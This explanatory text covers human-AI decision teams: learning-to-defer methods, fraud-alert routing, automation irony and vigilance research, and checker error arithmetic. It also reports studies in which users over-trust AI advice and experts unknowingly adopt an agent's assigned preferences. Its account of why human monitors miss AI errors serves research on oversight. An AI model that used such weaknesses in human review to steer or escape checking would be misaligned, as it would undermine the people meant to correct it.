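Mistakenly sending a routine alert for review does more harm when time is short, because it also takes a place that could have gone to an unusual alert. With 150 reviews available, the team falls below 870 if more than 20 go to routine alerts.

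The limit of 905 applies only to a rule that knows nothing about an alert except whether it is routine or unusual. If the AI and the people made their errors independently, at least one of them would be right on about 972 alerts, and a rule with more information about each alert could get closer to that number. But people and AI often find the same cases hard, which reduces the number of alerts that at least one of them gets right.

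### Learning to defer

In 2018 David Madras, Toni Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed learning to defer, in which a program learns both how to answer and when to hand a case to a person. Each training example must include the information available to the AI, the correct answer and a person's answer. For a chest X-ray, the correct answer might come from a panel of three radiologists, and the person's answer from a fourth.

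Training adjusts the classifier and the routing rule together to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the team does. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, write it as

L(*m*, *r*) = E[ 1{*m*(X) ≠ Y} · 1{*r*(X) = 0} + 1{*h*(Z) ≠ Y} · 1{*r*(X) = 1} ]

- X is the information the AI receives, such as the X-ray, and Y is the correct answer.
- *m*(X) is the classifier's answer.
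- *r*(X) is the routing decision: 0 if the AI keeps the case and 1 if it defers.
- Z is what the person knows, which may include things the AI never receives, and *h*(Z) is the person's answer.
- 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false.
- E is the average over all cases.

Only one of the two terms can apply to any case, so L is the share of cases the team gets wrong. In the 1,000-alert example, the best routing gives a loss of 0.095. Designers can add a penalty for each use of the person's time, or cap the share of cases the AI may defer.

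The ideal routing rule follows from this loss. For a case with information *x*, the AI should defer if

P(*h*(Z) = Y | X = *x*) ≥ max over *y* of P(Y = *y* | X = *x*)

The left side is the person's chance of being right on such a case, and the right side is the chance that the most likely answer is correct. The case goes to the person or the program, depending on which is more likely to be right. If a person were 80% accurate on every kind of case, this rule would be an ordinary confidence threshold set at 80%. Learning to defer improves on a threshold when the person's accuracy varies from case to case and the program can predict how it varies.

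L is hard to minimise directly because a tiny change to the model usually changes no decisions, so the error count doesn't show which way to adjust the model. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag got around this by treating "defer" as one more category. Training raises the score of the correct answer on every case, and also raises the score of "defer" on each case that the person got right. In use, the system chooses the option with the highest score. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this substitute loss leads to the ideal rule. Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick later showed that this method gives poor estimates of the person's chance of being right, and proposed a version that gives better ones.

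Training the AI and the routing rule together helps most when the AI is too simple to do well on every case. Its errors on cases deferred to people do not count, so it can specialise in the cases it will keep. In theory, this advantage disappears with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, because the best answer to any case is then the most likely one, however the other cases are routed.

Specialisation also has a practical risk because, if the staff are away, the AI has to decide cases that training allowed it to neglect. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) therefore train the two parts separately in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*.

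### Why the best rule is hard to find

Mozannar and Sontag's guarantee requires a very flexible model, but hospitals often have too little data to train one, because each example needs a person's answer as well as the correct one. Mozannar and colleagues therefore studied linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off. If a linear classifier that makes no errors on a dataset exists, a computer can find one in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The researchers proved that adding a linear routing rule makes the problem much harder. Even if a perfect pair of classifier and routing rule exists, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%. The proof assumes that NP and RP, two classes of problem, are different, as most computer scientists believe.

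In the proof, the person answers "no" to every case, so the team answers "yes" only if the routing rule sends the case to the classifier and the classifier outputs "yes". Finding a routing rule and a classifier with which the team makes no errors therefore means finding two linear conditions that are both true for exactly the "yes" cases, which Subhash Khot and Rishi Saket had already shown to be hard.

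This result concerns the worst case, and a particular hospital's data may be much easier. For datasets of moderate size, Mozannar and colleagues give an exact method that commercial optimisation software can run. For larger datasets, they offer a new substitute loss whose minimum is a perfect pair whenever one exists, although training may not reach that minimum. The difficulty also appeared in their experiments, where every earlier method they tried failed to find a good pair on artificial data for which a perfect linear pair existed.

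### Several analysts, limited time and unequal errors

With several people, the ideal rule sends each case to whichever of them, or the AI, is most likely to be right. But if one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, this rule gives her every case, and she doesn't have time for them all. The algorithm therefore has to assign a whole batch of cases at once. Suppose Ana is right 95% of the time on one alert and 90% on a second, Ben is right 90% and 60% of the time, and each has time for only one. An algorithm that takes the alerts in order gives Ana the first, because she is more likely than Ben to get it right, and leaves Ben the second, for an average of 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping them raises the average to 1.80.

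Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, built DeCCaF, a system that does this for bank-account applications. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another estimates each analyst's chance of being right on each application. A solver then looks for the assignment with the most expected correct decisions, within each analyst's daily capacity. The system can learn from records in which only one analyst reviewed each case, as is normal in a bank, while many earlier methods needed every analyst's answer to every training case. DeSalvo and colleagues needed fewer answers in 2025 because they asked only some of the experts about each case, according to *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026).

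DeCCaF also allows for errors with unequal costs by giving more weight to the costlier ones during training. Let a missed fraud cost 1 and a wrongly rejected customer cost λ. If an application has probability *p* of being fraudulent, rejecting it costs λ(1 − *p*) on average and accepting it costs *p*, so the bank should reject it when *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). In the main setting, λ is 0.057, which makes a missed fraud about 17.5 times as bad as a wrongly rejected customer. The bank should then reject any application with more than a 5.4% chance of being fraudulent.

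Alves and colleagues tested the system on artificial applications modelled on real ones, with nine simulated analysts. A separate model first flagged suspicious applications as alerts, and the table gives the average cost of errors per 100 alerts. In the column with more alerts, that model flagged 15% of legitimate applications instead of 5%.

| Who decides the alerts | Fewer alerts | More alerts |
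|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the bank rejects every alert | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| AI alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and AI, assigned at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Analysts and AI, assigned by an earlier deferral method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Analysts and AI, assigned by DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4% across all settings. Much of DeCCaF's advantage over the AI alone in the table came from involving analysts at all, since random assignment achieved about 49% of that advantage with fewer alerts and 62% with more. When false alarms cost the least and there were fewer alerts, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. The test gave the AI and each analyst roughly a tenth of the alerts, so it measures how well DeCCaF chose who should get each alert but provides little evidence about how many alerts the bank should automate.

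*FiFAR*, an earlier Feedzai benchmark (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), gives less support for modelling individual analysts. Alves and colleagues simulated 50 analysts and tested a simple rule that rejected the applications with the highest risk scores, gave the next highest to analysts at random, and accepted the rest. In a typical scenario, the cost of errors was 753 under this rule, compared with 918 for the AI alone and 780 for two methods that predicted each analyst's mistakes. Alves and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts were good at catching them. Predicting mistakes did help when the simulated analysts had simpler habits, such as a strong bias against older applicants. A bank with few records per analyst may therefore do better with the simple risk-score rule.

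If the algorithm sends the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, that analyst's error rate rises, and managers who compare error rates may wrongly conclude that the analyst is performing badly. Alves and colleagues suggest in the DeCCaF paper that each analyst should regularly get some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and supply new training data.

### When people's accuracy changes

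The loss function assumes that a person given the same information always gives the same answer, but people get tired. In one study, 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy women early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites this result as a reason to make the ideal rule depend on time. The paper's system compares the AI's confidence with the person's chance of being right at that moment. It estimates that chance from how accuracy usually changes over a session and from whether the person's recent answers were correct.

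They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired during each working day. The team's average AUROC was 0.836, compared with 0.792 for a system that learned a separate rule for each weekday but ignored the time of day. The fatigue pattern came from a study of real trainee radiologists, but the researchers exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a hospital would probably be smaller. When they replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled everyday images, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, the last too small to distinguish from chance.

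The system gets data on a person's accuracy only from the cases it defers to them. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it has no new answers to show that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest still deferring an occasional case to check.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people tire with each case the AI defers to them, rather than simply as the session goes on. Deferring a case now makes the person a little worse at the next one, so the algorithm has to plan ahead and defer the cases where the person's judgment helps most. The designer sets upper and lower limits on the share of cases that people handle. In simulations, the method was more accurate than earlier methods that automated the same share of cases.

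The set of available people can also change. The method in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) learns whom to ask as it goes. On an image task, it chose more accurate experts than a rule that deferred when confidence was below 50% and picked an expert at random.

Deferral may also change how people judge the cases they receive. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which belonged to the rarer category. When allowed to defer a tenth of all cases, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. This may be sensible, since rare cases are harder for the AI, but people then see a higher share of rare cases than the full set contains.

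The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People correctly identified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine-tenths were. They also did worse on non-smooth galaxies when those were the majority. Overall accuracy was 75% with an even mix and about 65% with the uneven mixes, though this difference was not statistically significant. Pesenti and colleagues think people expected a more even mix and, after a long run of the same answer, wrongly switched to the other.

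The participants were not experts, and nobody told them what mix to expect or whether their answers were correct, so radiologists might behave differently. Still, the study suggests that the analysts' 80% accuracy in the 1,000-alert example might not hold once they see only unusual alerts. If the bank measured that accuracy on a normal mix, it should measure it again on the unusual ones.

### Training the AI for the team's result

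In the approaches described so far, an algorithm decides who gets each case. When the AI only advises, the person decides, by either accepting the advice or working the case out alone. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argue in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) that in this setting developers should train the AI to improve the team's result instead of its own accuracy.

In their model, a correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. Working out a case alone costs the person λ points of effort, a different λ from the one in the fraud example, and gives the right answer with probability *a*. If the AI is right with probability *p*, accepting its advice earns *p* − β(1 − *p*) on average, and working the case out earns *a* − β(1 − *a*) − λ. A rational person therefore accepts when

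*p* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β)

In the main experiments, people are always right when they do the task themselves (*a* = 1), β is 1 and λ is 0.5. They therefore accept the AI's advice when its confidence is at least 75%.

A made-up case shows how a team can score higher with a less accurate AI. One AI has a well-calibrated confidence of 74% in each of 100 answers. People never accept its advice and earn 50 points by doing all the work themselves. Another AI has 95% confidence in 50 answers and 50% in the rest, so its overall accuracy is only 72.5%. People accept the first 50 answers, which earn 45 points, and work out the other 50 themselves for 25 more, bringing the team's total to 70.

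Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with two types of model on six datasets, four of them real. For each of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, they trained one version for accuracy and another for the team's expected points, assuming that people follow the rule above. The second version gave the team more expected points in 10 of the 12. On hospital records used to predict which patients would die, training the simpler model for expected points lowered its accuracy from 88.1% to 87.7% but raised the team's expected points per case from 0.694 to 0.760.

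However, the points the team actually earned on those records fell from 0.800 to 0.765. They fell in all eight comparisons on real data and rose only on artificial datasets. Expected points depend on the probability the AI gives to the correct answer, so retraining can raise them by making the model more confident about answers it already had right, without improving any decision. On one credit dataset, the retrained model had low confidence on every case, so people handled them all and earned 0.5 points per case, compared with 0.575 for the more accurate version.

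Bansal and colleagues found that this mismatch remained when they searched exhaustively through simple models with two features, so the training procedure alone did not explain it. When they searched directly for the models that earned the most points, they found better ones on four of the six datasets, but the gain was less than 0.01 points per case on the two of those four that were real. Their argument that the most accurate AI need not be the best teammate is sound, but their experiments do not show that this way of training improves decisions on real data.

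People sometimes reject good advice, and checking advice they disagree with takes time. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, account for both in training. Their system predicts how likely a person is to accept a contradicting recommendation on each case, and training gives more weight to errors on cases where the person would accept it. Training also penalizes each disagreement, and the system withholds advice that the person would probably reject. This saves effort, but it can leave people without advice on cases where they are confidently wrong.

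### Prediction sets

An AI can also narrow the options and leave the choice to the person. For example, it might give a doctor a short list of diseases that very probably contains the right one. Developers usually build such a list, called a prediction set, with conformal prediction. The developer takes, say, 99 old cases with known answers and records the probability the AI assigned to the correct answer in each. To include the right answer 90% of the time, the developer sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and uses the 90th as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 15%, each new patient's set contains every disease to which the AI assigns a probability of at least 15%. The set might contain one disease in an easy case and five in a hard one.

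The 90% guarantee holds even if the AI's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as new patients resemble the old ones. But the guarantee is an average over all patients, so the set may omit the right answer far more often for people with a rare disease.

If the doctor must choose from the set, the team's accuracy is the chance that the set contains the right answer, multiplied by the chance that the doctor then picks it. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time without help, and the sets contain the right answer 95% of the time. The sets improve accuracy only if the doctor picks the right answer from more than 84% of the sets that contain it.

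Allowing the doctor to choose a disease outside the set can make the result worse, even though it seems safer. Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez tested this in an image-labelling experiment with 2,751 participants, published in 2024. People who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could overrule it. But labelling everyday images is not high-stakes work, and a doctor may have good reasons to overrule a set, such as a test result the AI never received.

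Prediction sets suit tasks with many possible answers. Fraud detection has only two, so a set usually contains either one answer, which leaves the analyst nothing to choose, or both, which doesn't narrow the choice. The method then works much like a confidence threshold.

### Dividing a case into sub-tasks

A team can also split the work on a single case. Few experiments have tested this, but medical screening offers examples. In many European countries, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes three ways to add AI. The AI can replace one of the two readers, sort the images before anyone reads them, or mark suspicious areas for both radiologists. The same software could do any of these jobs, but an error would have different effects in each. If the AI missed a tumour while replacing a reader, the other reader might still see it.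 If it missed one while sorting, it could put the image in a group that gets less attention.

When one step depends on another, errors build up. If an AI finds 95% of tumours and a radiologist correctly judges 90% of those it finds, the team correctly identifies only 85.5%. Designers can reduce this loss by having people check the answers that would do the most harm if wrong.

*AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* describes such a design for liver cancer. One program looks for lesions in ultrasound images, and another judges whether the patient should come back for more tests. Radiologists check the images in which the first program finds nothing and the patients the second would not call back, because the software could miss cancer in these cases. In a simulation on 4,021 images, this cut the radiologists' workload by 54.5%. The team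 detected cancer about as well as the original procedure did and raised fewer false alarms.

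## Why a person is a weak backup for automation

Analysts who share a bank's alerts with software still decide cases every day, but a pilot monitoring an autopilot or an engineer in an automated power plant may have nothing to decide for hours. People are bad at watching for rare failures, and long periods of watching leave them less able to deal with the failures they do notice. This makes it harder to combine a machine's consistency with human judgment in an emergency by keeping a person ready to take over.

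### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper mostly about industrial plants. Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, used "irony" for a situation that produces the direct opposite of what people would expect. Her main argument has four steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify. That leaves operators with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, including emergencies.
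2. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong. The process then needs unusual actions, so they need more skill than normal and a lighter workload.
3. People keep skills by using them, and automation removes most of their chances to do so.
4. The better the automation works, therefore, the less prepared operators are when it fails.

An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has spent years watching automation run the plant may have become inexperienced again. During a fault, such an operator may not be able to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

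Bainbridge also argued that monitoring a computer's decisions is "an impossible task" for the operator. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. The computer works too fast for anyone to follow, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to judge the results.

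A person can still be a good backup in some jobs, because checking can be much easier than doing. A passenger can see that a car is heading for a wall without being a better driver than the software. People are also less likely to lose their skills when they keep doing the work themselves. For example, nurses who see CONCERN's coloured icon still assess patients on every shift.

Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, rather than a human backup, for failures that develop within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

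### What goes wrong

The first problem is that people cannot stay vigilant for long. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge concluded from such studies that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for much more than half an hour. She added that making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

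People also miss rare things when they are actively searching. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task resembling baggage screening. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The effect is not universal, since people who sorted galaxies without feedback in a study by Pesenti and colleagues were too ready to report the rarer type.

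A person monitoring automation can also lose situation awareness, the understanding of what is happening that lets them predict what comes next. Bainbridge noted that operators running a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from automation doesn't have that time. The automation may also have hidden a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer could. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task and then made the software fail. People who had understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do.

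Even a simple takeover can be slow. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found in 2017 that drivers in a simulator needed between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than 700 metres in 26 seconds.

Automation bias affects even people who are paying attention. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the software did not flag it. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

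The loss of skill takes longer to appear. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

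Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend this worry to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that using agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and some of its evidence, such as brain activity during essay writing, is far removed from control-room work.

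### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot steered by position data from a GPS receiver. Within about an hour the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver chirped for about a second, displayed a small code, and began to estimate the ship's position from its speed and heading. These estimates did not account for the wind and current, which were pushing the ship off its route.

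Nobody noticed for more than a day. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, as procedure required, but they took it from the same GPS receiver and did not compare it with a second positioning system that was working on the bridge. When a buoy appeared on the radar roughly where they expected one, the chief officer mistook it for the buoy on their route. Later the second officer told the captain that he had seen the next buoy when he had not. About 34 hours after leaving port, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

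The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automation, their training, and the design of the bridge equipment. The hourly plotting is an example of Bainbridge's log, and a second officer copying down the same GPS positions would not have helped. A simple program that compared the two positioning systems could have sounded an alarm on the first day. Bainbridge thought automatic alarms had to spot unlikely faults, although somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails.

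### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation improved performance while it worked, but tended to make performance worse when it failed and to reduce situation awareness. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. The National Academies committee accepted the finding and added that automation frees people to do other tasks, which draws their attention away from the automation. Intermediate levels of automation help people stay aware of the situation, but the committee judged that this is usually not enough to solve the problem.

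Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the finding applied outside the laboratory. They did not find the predicted trade-off when they studied professional operators in a nuclear power plant simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that the study had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. The disagreement matters because many of the pooled experiments used simple tasks and people with little training, while professionals have colleagues, procedures and years of experience. Experiments in which automation fails unexpectedly during realistic professional work could settle the disagreement, but they are rare because they are expensive.

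Even if the effect is real, more automation can still be the better choice. Suppose more automation raises a team's accuracy from 95% to 99% when the automation works but lowers it from 80% to 40% when the automation fails, which happens in 1% of cases. Overall accuracy rises from about 94.9% to 98.4%. The team is worse off only if an error during a failure does more than about ten times as much harm as a routine one. That could easily be true in aviation or nuclear power, but probably not in sorting invoices.

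### How much a checker adds

Suppose an AI makes an error in 1 of every 10,000 cases and a person checks every decision. If the person catches 90% of the errors, 1 in 100,000 cases ends in an uncaught error. If the person catches only 30%, as a bored checker might, 7 in 100,000 do. The table shows these results per million cases, as well as the results for an AI that makes a tenth as many errors.

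| AI's error rate | Errors the checker catches | Uncaught errors per million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 70 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30% | 7 |

If a better AI makes the person checking it less attentive, much of the improvement disappears. If an AI makes 100 errors per million and the person catches 90% of them, 10 go uncaught. If the AI then becomes ten times more accurate but the person catches only 30% of its errors, 7 per million still go uncaught.

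Checkers also introduce errors. In a million cases, the less accurate AI makes 100 errors and 999,900 correct decisions. If a checker catches 90 of the errors but wrongly reverses more than 90 of the correct decisions, or about 1 in 11,000, the team makes more errors than the AI alone. For a checker who catches 30% of errors, the limit is about 1 in 33,000. Few people are that accurate at any task. Checkers can be wrong more often without adding errors if they can ask for a second look instead of reversing the decision, because a mistaken suspicion then mainly causes delay.

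An organisation will struggle to find out which row of the table applies to it. Someone who checks 200 cases a day for 220 days a year sees 44,000 cases, of which only four or five contain an error. It would take years of such records to tell a 90% catch rate from a 30% one, and an error that nobody catches may never appear in them. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, therefore treats human review as a control that needs testing too. It lists workload, missing information and badly placed approval steps among the things that can weaken human review.

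### Evidence from newer AI systems

A monitor who is unsure should say so, because that prompts a call to a colleague or a decision to stop. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice changes how readily people admit they are unsure. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong, and in one experiment they replaced the live AI with prepared wrong answers. Participants chose whether to ask the AI in the first four experiments, while in the fifth its answer appeared automatically.

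| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice always shown) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (advice always shown) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked the AI slightly less often and got 17% right with its help, but they still almost never declined to answer.

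Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong, so consulting it was reasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues found that several stronger models often answered most of the questions correctly. The experiments show how people treat advice they cannot check, as a monitor must when the AI fails in an unfamiliar way. They are weaker evidence about trained staff, who have more at stake than the 10 cents in the experiments.

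In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin did use experts. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to evaluate a fictional farming programme with the help of Anthropic's coding agent. The specialists had to make four choices of method and a final recommendation, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour each time. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the specialists did not know about the coin flip.

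On the four choices of method, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, about 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

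Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not an error, and deferring on a close call can save time. But deferring is a problem for organisations that count the expert's approval as an independent check. If many teams use the same agent, their experts may agree only because it persuaded them all. The agent also had benefits. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, although this comparison was not randomised.

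Evidence from everyday work is thinner and more mixed. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's analysis of nearly 10,000 conversations found that users checked polished output less often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index*. Yet Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users of the coding agent approve fewer individual steps but interrupt it more often during complex tasks. They may be saving their attention for the work that needs it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, so nobody knows how well their results apply to real jobs.

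### Remedies

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, warn that training, procedures and better design can backfire in the same way as automation. Bainbridge had already noticed one example, in which companies train operators to follow written procedures and then rely on them to improvise when the procedures don't fit.

**Practice without the AI.** Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. The National Academies committee cites studies in which periods of manual work reduced workload, improved performance and preserved skills. But if the AI is better than the person, manual practice on real cases exposes patients or passengers to more errors. A little practice may also not be enough. The Polish doctors were still doing some colonoscopies without AI, and their detection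 rate in those fell. Simulators do not put patients or passengers at risk, but they can reproduce only the faults that somebody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies.

**Training on the AI's failures.** Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated plant with the help of an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared ways of introducing 60 people to an AI partner in a simulated reconnaissance game. One group read six pages about how the AI worked, including its strengths and weaknesses, another practised with it, and a third got only basic instructions. The first two groups worked out good strategies sooner than the third. The group that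 read the document understood the AI best but became too cautious to score highly, so the researchers recommend combining the document with practice. They did not test whether either method helps people notice when the AI fails.

Organisations can also plant errors in real work. Airport security systems insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell screeners afterwards which weapons were fake. This gives screeners practice and lets managers measure how many of the fake weapons they catch. Bainbridge warned that deliberately making a computer fail more often would destroy operators' trust in it. Telling people promptly that an error was planted should reduce that problem, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

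**Deciding first.** Software can ask people for their own answer before it shows the AI's. Experiments have found that such prompts reduce over-reliance, but people like them less than easier interfaces, as *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes. Deciding first may give little protection against an AI that argues back. In the Anthropic study, participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other option than when it agreed with them. The method also takes up most of the time the AI was meant to save, and it cannot work for a pilot watching an autopilot, because the autopilot acts continuously.

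Of these remedies, having people review fewer but better-chosen tasks changes the monitor's job the most. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Selecting cases for review also makes errors more common among the cases reviewers see. Suppose a filter picks out 1% of the cases from the AI that makes 100 errors in a million, and these contain half of the errors. One in 200 of the selected cases then has an error, instead of one in 10,000. If reviewers who see errors that often catch 90% of them, they stop 45 errors, while inattentive reviewers who check all million cases and catch 30% stop only 30. The filter has to find at least a third of the AI's errors for selective review to stop as many as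 checking every case, and a confidence threshold may not find that many.

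## When a team beats both of its members

A checker who catches an AI's errors can still make the results worse by reversing its correct decisions. The same trade-off applies when the AI only advises and a person makes every decision. Good teams differ from bad ones mostly in how people act when they and the AI disagree.

### Eight reliance patterns

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, classify each decision by whether the person's own answer, the AI's advice and the final decision were each right. They call the eight possible combinations reliance patterns. Researchers can record these patterns only if people answer before they see the AI's advice.

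Suppose a doctor and an AI examine the same 100 scans. Alone, the AI would get 85 right and the doctor 80. The table shows one way their joint decisions could turn out.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's advice | Final decision | What happened | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Both were right | 70 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The doctor dropped an answer that both had right | 0 |
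| Wrong | Right | Right | The doctor accepted correct advice | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The doctor rejected correct advice | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The doctor resisted wrong advice | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The doctor followed wrong advice | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The doctor found an answer that both had missed | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both were wrong | 5 |

The team gets 70 + 6 + 6 = 82 scans right. This is augmentation, because the doctor alone would get 80, but not synergy, because the AI alone would get 85.

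As with the hotel reviews and bird images, we can also calculate the team's score from the AI's. The AI scored 85. The doctor corrected six of its errors but changed nine of its right answers to wrong ones, so the team scored 85 + 6 − 9 = 82.

The team therefore beats the AI only if people correct its wrong answers more often than they overturn its right ones. Campagner and colleagues call this condition Human Correction and prove that it is necessary and sufficient for synergy when the AI is more accurate than the person and nobody overturns an answer on which the two agree. If the person is more accurate, the team has to beat the person instead, so the advice must correct more human errors than it causes. In the example, it corrected six and caused four.

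The doctor and the AI disagreed on 25 scans. The AI was right on 15 of them and the doctor on 10, so always following the AI would have given 15 right answers. The doctor accepted 6 of the AI's 15 correct suggestions and rejected 6 of its 10 wrong ones, which gave 12 right answers, slightly fewer than tossing a coin would on average. If the doctor could always tell who was right, the team's total would have been 95. To beat the AI while still rejecting six of its wrong suggestions, the doctor would have to accept at least 10 of the correct ones.

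A more accurate AI makes it harder for a doctor to correct more errors than they introduce. If the AI read 95 of 100 scans correctly, the doctor could correct at most five errors but could change up to 95 right answers to wrong ones.

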